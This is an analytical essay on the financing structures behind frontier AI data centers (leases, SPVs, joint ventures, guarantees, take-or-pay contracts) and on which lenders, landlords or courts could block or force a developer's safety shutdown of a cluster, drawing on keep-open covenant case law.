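# Who could block or force a shutdown of frontier AI computing financed by debt and joint ventures

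## Who owns, finances and rents frontier computing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that train and run them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, use clusters, which are thousands of specialized chips working together on one job in a data center. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the largest AI labs' spending plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well above their current profits. Outside investors therefore supply much of the money, and other companies often own the buildings and the chips. As a result, a developer (the company that trains and runs the models, whether or not it owns the computers) may need someone else's agreement to shut a cluster down, and others may be able to shut it down without the developer's agreement.

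"Shutdown" can mean a pause, decommissioning or a handover. A pause temporarily stops some use of a cluster, such as training, for safety reasons, and leaves every chip in place. Decommissioning permanently takes chips or a site out of service, which removes something a lender may be counting on. A handover passes control of the cluster to another operator, such as a government, a rival or a supplier, which adds a new party to existing contracts. Companies keep many of those contracts private or file them with passages redacted, so for many clusters outsiders can't say exactly whose consent each kind of shutdown would require.

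### Building, power, chips and weights

Running a model requires a building, electricity, chips and the model's weights. One company can own all of these, but in the expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, ownership is split among several companies.

Anthropic's new chips will go into five data centers with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, a dedicated project company at each site borrows the construction money and owns the building, and together these companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion. A sponsor backs each project company and provides the land, permits and grid connection. At Lake Mariner, the sponsor is TeraWulf. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space and sublets it to Anthropic.

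Data center builders contract for power separately. According to *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a market survey by the law firm White & Case, they either sign a purchase agreement with an electric utility or contract with a generating company for a plant that serves only their site. Such plants can have their own lenders. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists loans for turbines and other equipment to Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus in Texas. The loans carry interest rates of 12.3 to 16.9 percent and are secured by the equipment. Such a lender has a claim on the generating equipment but may have no contract with the company whose model uses the electricity.

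Chips go out of date sooner than buildings, so their leases are shorter. Fluidstack's first lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Anthropic leases its chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), for five years. Another company, AI XPV Platform, owns the chips and has a different set of lenders from those who financed the buildings.

The weights are the numbers that training produces and that define the model. The developer can copy them as a file to another cluster. Epoch AI lists the chip racks and finished buildings, but not the weights, as the property that investors can fall back on in the Anthropic deals. By that account, an investor who took the racks would gain no right to the model that had been running on them. A lender to the developer itself could negotiate a claim on everything the developer owns, including the weights, but the loan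 agreements that would show whether any lender has done so are not public.

### How rent repays the lenders

In the basic arrangement, investors lend to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction that holds the asset, the contracts and the debt separately from its sponsor. The SPV buys or builds the asset, rents it to a tenant, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan. A guarantor may promise to pay if the tenant does not.

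Anthropic, the tenant, first committed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Because of that commitment, investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend AI XPV Platform $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment. Epoch AI expects them to have released around $24 billion by summer 2027. Partway through such a schedule, a cluster's financing consists partly of debt already owed and partly of money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out.

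The loan is secured, with the racks as collateral, so the lenders can take or sell the racks if the borrower defaults. A default is a failure to pay or a breach of another promise that the contract treats as equally serious. A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay someone else's debt, and a backstop is a guarantee that covers part of a tenant's or borrower's obligations if it defaults. Broadcom, a supplier of the TPU systems, backstops $30 billion of the chip debt. Google, which trains models that compete with Anthropic's, backstops part of Fluidstack's rent.

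Lenders to the same SPV can face very different risks. The investors in AI XPV Platform hold three classes of debt. Two senior classes, of $6 billion and $24 billion, have Broadcom's support and are repaid first; the larger earns 5.75 percent. The junior class, of $4.5 billion, has neither advantage and earns 8.5 percent. Its holders depend on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks, so they are the most exposed to any interruption in the rent.

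Data centers financed by debt may have little cash to spare after paying their lenders. Meta is building a very large data center called Hyperion in Louisiana. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes its lenders. If that cash fell by more than about 11 percent, the project could not pay its lenders in full out of income.

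The chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion at SB Energy's campus in Ohio. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the guarantee's trigger as "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events". On that wording, a tenant that paused its work would not trigger the guarantee if it kept paying, but could if it stopped paying, even for a responsible reason. Some tenants need no guarantor. SpaceX, which has an AI division, has arranged a lease of graphics processors (GPUs) worth up to $51.3 billion on its own credit, with 15 percent of its own cash going in first.

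### Tenant, customer, partner or borrower

A developer can have any of four roles in these arrangements, and its role determines what it can stop on its own and what it will still owe afterwards.

As a **tenant**, an AI developer leases a building, chips, or both. Anthropic leases its TPUs this way. A tenant of chips normally decides what they compute, so it can end a training run by instructing its own staff, but it still owes rent. Under a triple-net lease, which is common for data centers, it also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance. Because someone else owns the racks, the tenant could not simply scrap them if it concluded they were too dangerous to leave in service.

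A **cloud customer** buys computing as a service from a company that operates the machines. It can easily withdraw its own work, but the chips may stay in use if the service contract lets the operator give them to another customer. The customer is also exposed to agreements it never signed. In New Mexico, Oracle has committed to lease a site called Project Jupiter, part of the Stargate program that OpenAI and SoftBank lead. Peck (2026) reports in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that this commitment helped the site's builders borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks. A developer that bought computing from Oracle there would have no contract with the landlord or the banks, but could still lose the machines because of a dispute among those parties.

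Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack falls somewhere between these two positions. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic leases from Fluidstack and also pays it for deployment and operating services. The distinction could matter a good deal in a dispute, because a lease usually carries a right to occupy and a service contract usually does not. Determining which rights Anthropic has would require seeing the contract.

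The third seat is the **joint-venture member**. A joint venture is a jointly owned company whose partners divide the decisions by contract. White & Case describes the usual design: a technology company takes a minority stake in a holding company, a private credit firm takes the majority, and the holding company owns all of the SPV that owns the data center. The technology company can then raise very large sums without adding the debt to its own balance sheet, though it often still bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. Meta owns 20 percent of the Hyperion venture, and funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. Meta also owns 20 percent of a similar venture in El Paso, alongside funds that BlackRock runs. A partner with a fifth of the shares has a say over the future of the site, but its extent depends on the venture's agreement, which may list decisions that require a named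 partner's consent.

Finally, a developer that is a **borrower** owes the lenders directly and usually owns the machines. Large technology companies mostly borrow by selling ordinary bonds, which as a rule give the holders no claim on any particular cluster. Meta, for example, could retire chips it had bought with bond money, and its bondholders could not seize them. A developer that pledged its chips as collateral, as the cloud company CoreWeave does for many of its loans, would have less freedom to retire them, because a secured lender normally forbids the borrower to dispose of the collateral.

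One company often has several roles, even at a single site. At Hyperion, Meta is both partner and tenant, and it has promised to cover part of the loss if the leases end and the assets sell for less than an agreed minimum. Elsewhere it is only a borrower. Whether Meta or Anthropic can shut down "its" computing therefore depends on the particular cluster, and often on the particular layer of that cluster.

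### The debt market in late 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports figures from the US Federal Reserve's November review of financial stability. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Among nonfinancial companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe (investment-grade), advanced computing made up about 31 percent of the year's borrowing, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center builders, AI-related special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier portions of the construction debt.

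The separate $3 trillion figure in Lichtenberg's title covers commitments by seven large companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. More than $1 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun. More than $2 trillion is for residual value guarantees (promises to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount when its lease ends) and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. The total is a maximum and is not discounted for the years before payment falls due. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated it from the companies' filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent. The leases and orders matter more for a shutdown, because a company that wanted less computing would owe those itself.

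The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also from November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts the Bank's estimate of the borrowing at a little over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, or around 8 percent of investment-grade issuance. This looks much smaller than the Fed's estimate because it covers only the bonds of the largest cloud companies, while the Fed included many more borrowers and compared them with nonfinancial companies alone.

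Financing is circular when a supplier lends money or credit to a customer that uses it to buy the supplier's products. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's review, notes that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of the GPUs that serve as collateral, and that chip designers and large cloud companies often own shares in the smaller firms they support in this way. If the customer stops operating, such a supplier can lose sales and the value of its shares in the customer, and have to pay out on its guarantee, all at the same time.

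Investors had grown more nervous by the autumn. In September Oracle gave notice that it might delay payments at Project Jupiter, citing force majeure, the contract term for events outside a party's control. Its bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar, and the interest premium on debt for other sites rented by Oracle rose briefly. By late October Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, had cut its holdings in the debt of a Meta site and an Oracle site by about half. The rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook and, as Schmedders notes, extended it to the vehicles that had borrowed for Hyperion and El Paso. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring.

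Lenders are still lending, but they charge some borrowers far more than others. Cape Fear Advisors found rates of 7 percent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta and 8.28 percent on SpaceX's credit, about half what Fermi pays at the top of its range. Because these rates are for different borrowers, they are weak evidence that terms have tightened for everyone, although the Bank of England does report higher borrowing costs worldwide. Epoch AI wrote in August, a month before Oracle's notice, that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. According to Schmedders, AI suppliers lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November.

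## Can anyone compel a data center to keep running?

Suppose a developer switched off a rented cluster because it thought a training run had become dangerous. Its landlord or lenders could ask a court to order the developer to switch the machines back on, leave them off and demand money, or try to take the building or the chips. These actions would affect the developer very differently, though each could be described as a way to "block" a shutdown.

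A power to compel operation would let its holder seek a court order requiring the developer to restart the cluster or face punishment for contempt of court, usually a fine. It is the only one of the three powers that overrides the decision to shut down. Under a power to be paid, the cluster stays off and the developer owes rent or damages, which are compensation for a broken promise. Under a power to take possession, the developer loses the machines. Nobody could make it run its own model on them, but the new holder could rent them to someone else. Losing the chips could therefore defeat a shutdown meant to keep them idle, but not one meant only to stop that developer's training run.

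A landlord may prefer to take its space back rather than keep the tenant operating. Simon Property Group, one of the largest American mall owners, sued in 2017 to keep a tenant's shops open. According to Bloomberg Law's *Saks Fights Simon Property to Keep Two Store Locations Open* (2026), it has since tried to take back two stores that the bankrupt retailer Saks wants to keep running. A data center landlord with other customers waiting might also prefer an empty hall to one its tenant has restarted. But it couldn't always evict the tenant by changing the locks. Greenberg Traurig's *Making Lease Remedies Great Again* (2018) cites a New York case in which a landlord could retake premises without going to court only if the lease expressly allowed it, and warns that a landlord who evicts a tenant wrongfully may owe damages or have to let the tenant back in.

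Courts sometimes press a business to reopen by threatening to return its premises to the landlord. In a case that came before the Supreme Court of New Jersey (1970), the trial court had awarded a shopping center's owners possession of a supermarket unless the tenant resumed trading within 30 days. The Habitat Group's *Tenant that Doesn't Want to Cure Breach Not Entitled to Injunction* (2007) describes a similar dispute in New York, where the grocery chain Gristede's asked a judge to stop its landlord from ending the lease while they argued. The judge refused because Gristede's showed no sign of wanting to start operating again. A developer in that position could keep its cluster off but might lose the site.

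### The supermarket case

Specific performance is a court order to do what one promised in a contract. English and American judges treat it as exceptional and normally award damages instead. They are especially reluctant to order a business to stay open.

The leading English authority is a 1997 House of Lords decision, *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, which Estates Gazette reported in full. Argyll ran a Safeway supermarket in the largest shop in a Sheffield shopping center. It had a 35-year lease and had promised to keep the premises "open for retail trade during the usual hours of business in the locality". The shop lost about £70,000 in a year. In May 1995, with 19 years of the lease left, Argyll closed it and stripped out the fittings. Argyll admitted breaking its promise and agreed to pay damages, but the landlord wanted the shop open. The trial judge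 refused to order that. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade until 2014 or until someone else took over the lease, but the Lords unanimously restored the trial judge's decision.

Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, was chiefly worried about enforcement. A court can enforce such an order only by punishing disobedience as contempt, which he thought too severe for arguments about whether someone is running a shop properly. Managers who had already decided the business should close would have to make every decision under that threat, and the landlord could keep going back to court. He distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result. If a judge orders a tenant to repair a roof, somebody can inspect the finished work, whereas an order to run a supermarket may need repeated rulings for years.

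Lord Hoffmann also thought Argyll's promise was too vague to enforce with an order to stay open, since it didn't specify how much the shop had to sell or how much of the floor it had to use. Such an order could also give the landlord more than it had lost. If the closure cost the landlord £1 million and staying open would cost the tenant £5 million, the landlord could use the order to demand nearly £5 million to release the tenant, while damages would give it only £1 million. Lord Hoffmann allowed for exceptional cases, such as a party that threatened to stop performing as a form of blackmail, but he didn't think this was one. The landlord kept its claim for damages.

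Most of this reasoning applies to a data center at least as well as to a supermarket. A judge who ordered a developer to "operate" a cluster would have to decide how many chips must be in use and for what work, and would depend on engineers who might believe the work was unsafe. A landlord would be more likely to win an order to finish a half-built hall or repair a cooling system, because someone can check whether that work was done.

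However, the outcome can depend on which country's law governs the lease. Building Law Monthly's *Keep Open Covenant Held to Be Enforceable in Scotland* reports that in 2000 Scottish appeal judges refused to follow *Argyll* and held that a landlord could get a court order enforcing a promise to keep a shop open. Lord Hoffmann had noted that in Scotland, France and Germany the wronged party starts with a right to performance, though he suspected that judges there weighed much the same practical points as English judges.

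### When American courts have ordered a business to stay open

American lawyers call a promise like Argyll's a continuous-operation covenant. New York's courts have been unwilling to order businesses to keep such promises. In *Grossman v. Wegman's Food* (1973), a supermarket that had lost $615,000 in under three years moved out of a shopping plaza and offered to pay rent until the landlord found a replacement. The judges accepted that its absence would hurt the neighboring shops and might drive some away, but they refused to order it back because they would have had to supervise it for too long.

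A court may refuse to order a tenant to keep operating even if the tenant agreed to such an order in its lease. In *8600 Associates v. Wearguard Corp.* (1990), a work-clothes shop's lease entitled the landlord to an order if the shop closed, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to issue one and called refusal the majority rule. The shop took up about 1 percent of the shopping center, the landlord's losses were purely financial, and the landlord could find another tenant and charge Wearguard for the cost of doing so.

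Some courts, however, have ordered businesses to keep operating. In *Dover Shopping Center, Inc. v. Cushman's Sons, Inc.* (1960), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division upheld an order requiring a bakery chain to reopen a shop, even though the chain was still paying its minimum rent. The order was deliberately simple. It required Cushman's to open at the agreed hours with a salesperson and a sign, and set no rules for how to run the business or how good the bread should be.

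In *Massachusetts Mutual v. Associated Dry Goods* (1992), the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana ordered a department store to reopen and trade at least until trial, once the landlord had posted $1 million as security. The store occupied almost a sixth of a struggling mall, and its owner had planned to close it and keep paying rent for the remaining twelve years of the lease. Reopening would cost about $2.75 million. Judge Miller thought damages would be inadequate because nobody could measure the loss. Of the mall's 107 smaller storefronts, 47 were already empty, so no expert could later separate the harm caused by this closure from the mall's existing decline. Several other tenants also had the right to leave if the store stayed closed.

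Simon's 2017 suit produced the broadest order. Starbucks wanted to close its Teavana tea shops, 77 of which were in Simon's malls across 26 states. In *Simon Property Group, L.P. v. Starbucks Corp.* (2017), the Superior Court of Indiana ordered Starbucks to keep those 77 shops open until trial. Judge Heather Welch acknowledged that the loss of one small tea shop would not normally justify such an order. But Starbucks was a profitable company cutting costs, it had expressly accepted specific performance in 72 of the leases, and other tenants might copy it if it could pay and leave. Simon had to post a $15 million bond in case the order was later found to be wrong.

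The decision is a weak precedent. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Simon settles suit with Starbucks over closing Teavana stores*, the Indiana Supreme Court agreed to hear Starbucks's appeal, but the companies settled. Lesser, Gilbert and Dockwell (2018), in *When Mall Stores Move to Close, Simon Says Sue You*, note that Simon lost similar suits against Kenneth Cole and Wolverine, and that the rare earlier orders involved stores important enough to affect a whole mall.

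The landlords who won could point to a loss beyond the rent. That is easy in a mall, because each shop brings customers to the others. A landlord who rents a whole data center to one developer has no other tenants there, so its loss is mostly rent, which can be calculated. Judge Welch wrote that if rent had been Simon's entire loss, money would have been an appropriate remedy.

Shared infrastructure could strengthen the landlord's case. Judge Welch relied partly on an earlier Indiana decision about an electricity distributor that wanted to leave its power cooperative for a cheaper supplier. The courts made it keep buying from the cooperative until trial, partly because the remaining members would otherwise have to cover its share of the fixed costs and might then leave too. The owners of a power plant that served several data centers could make the same argument. But the distributor had promised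 to buy whatever power it needed from one supplier. If a developer made a promise like that, with no minimum purchase, it could switch off its chips and still comply by buying almost nothing.

Judges also consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant this kind of temporary order. Judge Welch took that mainly to mean holding companies to their contracts, and she gave less weight to hardships that Starbucks had brought on itself. A developer could argue that a forced restart would endanger people who had signed no contract. None of the retailers had such an argument, so these cases are a poor guide to how much proof of danger a judge would demand.

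I would expect a landlord's best chance to come early.

Courts can act within days to keep things as they are, before examining the merits. In the Wearguard dispute, a state judge who had not heard from the tenant ordered the shop to stay open, and the order stood until the federal court dissolved it. In *Millburn Mall Holdings, LLC v. Walgreens Eastern Co., Inc.*, a New Jersey Superior Court judge gave Walgreens, which had been closing a store, five days to restock it to 85 percent of its usual merchandise. For a pause planned to last a few weeks, such an order could matter more than the final judgment.

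### Paying for a site and using it

A developer that stops using a site breaks its lease only if it promised to use the site. Neither a promise to pay rent nor a clause limiting the permitted uses creates that duty. Argyll's lease allowed the premises to be used only as a food store, which Argyll could obey while the store was closed, but a separate clause required it to keep the store open.

Judges may find an implied duty to operate when the lease doesn't state one, usually because the tenant pays percentage rent, a share of its sales. In *Dover* the judges explained that courts generally read such a lease as requiring the tenant to occupy the premises and run the business with reasonable diligence. The argument for an implied duty is weaker if the tenant is unlikely ever to owe that share. Wegman's, for example, owed a percentage only on annual sales above $4.845 million, and its sales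 had never passed $1.292 million.

On this reasoning, a landlord who charges a fixed rent for a data center has little basis for claiming an implied duty to run it, while one who takes a share of the computing revenue has more. Take-or-pay contracts weigh clearly against an implied duty, since the buyer may decline the service. An express duty to operate would override these inferences, and outsiders cannot rule one out in an unpublished lease.

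### Idle, reassigned, removed or destroyed

If the developer owes only rent, it can leave the chips idle and pay. If it has promised to operate the site, whether it can idle them depends on the wording. A developer might satisfy a bare promise to keep a data center "in operation" by leaving the machines powered with no work to do. Argyll's clause was similar in that it set no level of trade. Walgreens's lease was far stricter and required the tenant to use the whole premises diligently so as to produce all the sales it could. A developer that had signed an equivalent clause for computing would breach it by leaving the chips idle.

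Moving chips from training to serving customers is the easiest kind of pause to defend, because the site remains in use, the chips keep earning money, and the lender's collateral stays in place. A landlord could object only if the contract specifically required training or the new work broke some other limit on use. A customer or partner to whom the developer had promised a trained model might have a claim, but under a different contract.

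If a developer wants to remove the chips from a data center, their ownership matters more than any duty to operate. A developer can generally remove chips that it owns and hasn't pledged as collateral, unless the lease forbids it. If the chips belong to someone else or secure a loan, the owner or lender could ask a court to order the developer to leave them in place or bring them back. Such orders avoid most of Lord Hoffmann's objections because it is easy to check whether a rack is in the building. Emptying a site also doesn't guarantee protection against an order to reopen it. Judge Miller ruled against the Indiana department store even though it had already sold more than three quarters of its stock.

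No court can order a developer to run chips that have been destroyed, but destroying them creates the largest liability. Under American law, someone who deliberately destroys another's goods commits a tort called conversion and normally owes the goods' full value. That would apply to a tenant such as Anthropic, whose leased TPUs belong to AI XPV Platform. The platform's lenders would also lose collateral, which would hurt the junior lenders most. Lenders can sometimes directly sue the person who damaged their collateral, even if that person never borrowed from them, though the conditions vary by state.

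Even a developer that owns its chips would break its loan agreement by destroying them if it had pledged them as collateral. Some states also make it a crime to destroy pledged property in order to defeat a lender's claim, and a safety motive would be relevant to whether the developer had that intent. American law excuses some destruction that is reasonably necessary to avert a public disaster, such as demolishing a house to stop a fire from spreading. A developer would struggle to use this defense if switching the chips off would have removed the immediate danger.

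A lender that learned in time of a plan to destroy the chips could ask a court to forbid it. The developer could comply by leaving the chips alone, so the court would not have to supervise the running of a business. Lenders and owners therefore have a much better chance of preventing destruction than of forcing a restart.

### Damages large enough to ruin a company

In practice, though, the right to be paid may amount to a veto on shutting down. A developer's legal freedom to switch off and pay might be of little use if abandoning a lease as large as Anthropic's chip lease would bankrupt the company.

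In the Court of Appeal's 1995 decision in *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, Lord Justice Millett traced the disagreement over whether courts should compel people to keep their promises to a quarrel between Sir Edward Coke and Lord Ellesmere. Coke thought people should be free to choose between keeping a promise and paying damages for breaking it, and resented courts that took the choice away. Millett thought modern economic theory supported Coke. However, people have this choice only if they can afford the damages.

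How much a developer owes depends heavily on the kind of shutdown. A developer that pauses training and keeps paying rent may owe no damages. One that abandons its lease owes compensation for the owner's loss, normally reduced by the owner's income from a new tenant. That loss could be far less than the remaining rent if other companies want the chips, but close to the full amount if demand for chips has collapsed or the developer has destroyed them.

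The threat could still keep a cluster running if the developer lacks the cash, because its directors might want to avoid insolvency. The objection is therefore stronger against a permanent shutdown by a company with thin reserves than against a short pause by a company that can cover the rent. Even in the first case, the creditor lacks a true veto, because it cannot insist that the machines run if the developer or a guarantor pays what is due.

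## Rent that is due whether or not the machines run

Rent is usually the largest expense a developer still owes after switching off a rented cluster. Lenders depend on that rent for repayment, so they press landlords to write leases in which almost nothing can reduce it. Under such a lease, a developer that leaves its chips idle for safety reasons still owes the full rent.

### What lenders want in a lease

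*The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes these terms from the lenders' side. The firm advises sponsors, lenders and investors on data center deals, including the financing of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and of a Michigan campus that Oracle rents. The briefing sets out what landlords should ask for, and a tenant with enough bargaining power may have refused some of it.

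Lenders prefer a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and repairs, because the landlord's income then doesn't fall when those costs rise. Oracle has four such leases in Michigan, and the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated $14 billion of the landlord's debt. Once construction ends, the landlord does not have to maintain even the structure of the buildings. KBRA also expects the leases to contain no service-level agreements, which are promises about reliability that often entitle a tenant to money back if they are broken. Because the landlord has so few duties, Oracle would rarely have grounds for paying less rent.

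Lenders also want the tenant to pay without set-off, meaning without deducting anything the landlord owes it. Suppose the rent is $20 million a month and the landlord owes the tenant $5 million for a cooling failure. With a right of set-off, the tenant could pay $15 million instead of paying the full $20 million and claiming the $5 million separately. For power cuts, Clifford Chance suggests that the tenant pay in full and then receive its credit from the cash left after the landlord pays its lenders, before the owners take any.

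Chip leases can be even stricter. Under the commercial code in nearly every American state, a business that leases equipment from an owner that only financed the purchase cannot revoke its promise to pay once it accepts the equipment. AI XPV Platform, which owns Anthropic's TPUs, looks like that kind of owner, but the lease is not public.

A cloud customer has no lease, but it can be in much the same position if it has signed a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for a fixed amount of computing each month whether or not it uses it. American courts have generally treated taking the goods and paying without taking them as two ways to perform such a contract, so the seller need not prove that the unused capacity cost it anything. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists take-or-pay commitments among the things that can support project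 finance, in which lenders rely on one project's cash rather than a company's whole business. Natural gas buyers with take-or-pay contracts can often take later what they have already paid for, but unused chip-hours cannot be saved, so a developer would get nothing for what it paid during a pause unless the seller had agreed to a credit.

Lenders object most strongly to a tenant's right to end the lease at will, known as termination for convenience. A tenant would use that right when rents had fallen or it needed less computing, which is also when a replacement would be hardest to find. Clifford Chance calls such a right a non-starter for a rated bond. The firm would let a tenant give up only part of the site, and only after a serious or chronic failure by the landlord or a prolonged force majeure event. It would also require the departing tenant to pay a fee large enough to cover the outstanding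 debt. A developer's own conclusion that a training run had become dangerous would not normally count as a landlord failure or force majeure.

One of the recommended terms lets a tenant stay if the landlord defaults and its lenders foreclose, as long as the tenant keeps paying rent. This would help a developer that pauses, because it could stay without running its machines, provided that nothing else in the lease requires it to operate.

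### Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion

Meta can leave its Hyperion leases every four years, which seems to break the rule against early exits. Lenders accepted this because Meta promised to cover much of their loss if it left. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee fueled a bidding war among the lenders.

Meta and Blue Owl's funds have a joint venture that borrowed through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds that mature in 2049 and pay 6.58 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that debt covers about 90 percent of the project's value. According to Meta (2025), the development budget is for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. That list omits chips, so Meta could probably remove them without affecting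 the bondholders' collateral.

Rent starts in June 2029, according to *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, a newsletter by the pseudonymous highyieldharry that draws on S&P's analysis of the bonds. The first leases therefore end in 2033, and later ones would end in 2037, 2041, 2045 and 2049. Meta cannot terminate during construction, and it owes full rent from the start date even if the buildings are late. *Study*, by another newsletter writer, findvalue23, adds that Meta would gradually get credit for rent it paid on unfinished buildings. On these accounts, Meta would still owe four years of rent even if it had decided in 2026 never to use the campus.

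If Meta gives up all or part of the campus at a renewal date, the owner puts that part up for sale. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula for the residual value guarantee:

Meta's payment = the larger of zero and (guaranteed minimum value − sale price)

If the guaranteed minimum were $20 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion after a $14 billion sale of the campus and nothing after a $22 billion sale. The exit fee that Clifford Chance recommends is harsher, because the tenant would owe it however much the empty site was worth.

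Accounts of the size of the guaranteed minimum differ. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides describe it as enough for the venture to pay off the bonds. S&P was slightly more cautious, writing that it would be enough "in most plausible cases". That phrase appears in Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which the environmental law group filed with Louisiana's utility regulator for two opponents of the project. A Wall Street Journal article attached to the motion reports that Meta would also have to return Blue Owl's investment with a modest profit. Meta described its payment as capped and subject to conditions but announced neither the cap nor the conditions, so outsiders cannot calculate the most it might owe.

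The guarantee covers only the first 16 years of operations, while the bonds run for 20 years after rent begins. This gap matters less than it seems because the 16 years, counted from June 2029, end in June 2045, the last renewal date. If Meta renewed then, it would owe rent until the bonds matured. If it left, the guarantee would apparently still cover the exit.

The bondholders need this protection because Beignet will have little cash to spare. Schmedders cites a ratio of cash to debt payments of 1.12, so Beignet's cash can fall by 10.7 percent (0.12 ÷ 1.12) and still cover the payments. KBRA expects an average ratio of 1.14 at Oracle's Michigan campus, which leaves room for a fall of 12.3 percent.

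If Beignet repaid $27.3 billion in equal annual installments from 2029 to 2049, it would owe bondholders roughly $2.5 billion a year. At a ratio of 1.12, the rent left after running costs would be about $2.8 billion, or $300 million more than the debt payments. The actual repayment schedule is not public, so these figures and those below are only illustrations. Meta is the sole tenant and can give up part of the campus while keeping the rest. If it gave up space that accounts for a little over a tenth of the rent, Beignet could not cover its debt payments unless a sale and the guarantee paid off enough of the debt.

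### Pausing and continuing to pay

Suppose Meta stopped all training at Hyperion for six weeks in 2031. On the figures above, it would owe about $320 million in rent for those weeks, the same as if it had kept training. The rent therefore does not make pausing more expensive than carrying on. The pause would cost Meta the value of what the idle machines would have produced, less any savings on electricity.

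Those savings could be small. Laidley, the project company that buys Hyperion's power, has a 15-year contract with the utility Entergy Louisiana. According to Entergy, as cited by Earthjustice, the contract's minimum monthly charges should cover the yearly cost of the new power plants and lines during those 15 years. Meta's rent is supposed to cover the campus's operating costs, including power. If Meta used less electricity, it would save only the part of the bill above the minimum. The contract therefore works much like a take-or-pay agreement, even though Entergy has no part in the bond deal.

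Beignet's bondholders would have little reason to object, because they would be paid on time. The guarantee would not apply either, since Meta would not have ended a lease. Meta could still be in breach if the leases require it to operate the campus, but they are unpublished. If the pause continued, Meta would have to decide by June 2033 whether to commit to another four years of rent, roughly $11 billion, for a campus it was not using.

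Meta can pay rent on an idle campus out of its advertising income. A developer that earns its money from the models on the paused machines would lose that income and still owe the same rent.

### Leaving at a renewal date

Meta's lawful way to leave for good is to decline to renew its lease. The table below shows what that might cost, in billions of dollars. The estimates are based on equal annual installments, a guaranteed minimum equal to the remaining debt, a cap too high to affect the result, and the sale of the whole campus. The last column shows the rent left on a hypothetical 20-year lease that Meta could not end early, discounted at the bonds' interest rate because later payments are worth less than immediate ones.

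| Exit in June | Debt remaining | Meta pays if the campus sells for $20 billion | Meta pays if it sells for $10 billion | Discounted rent left on a 20-year lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| 2037 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 22.7 |
| 2041 | 15.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 17.0 |
| 2045 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The sale price depends partly on why Meta is leaving. If Meta alone had lost confidence in its models and other companies still wanted computing, the campus might sell for more than the guaranteed minimum, and Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee. If the whole industry were cutting back, perhaps because several developers had found the same danger, buyers might be scarce and the guarantee would cost Meta the most. Obsolete buildings could also lower the price, since a hall designed for one generation of chips may lack the cooling or power for the next.

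The rating agencies disagree about how much weight to give this obligation. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal put the campus well above the guaranteed value. Moody's warned in February 2026 that short leases backed by such guarantees can understate a tenant's real commitment, and said it might adjust its own debt figures. Under American accounting rules, Meta need not record later leases until renewal is reasonably certain, or the guarantee until payment is probable. Both can stay off its balance sheet even though, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, Meta must eventually either renew or leave. S&P's reasoning is sound if Meta alone leaves in a strong market, but it is much weaker for an industry-wide shutdown, which would make the appraisal out of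 date.

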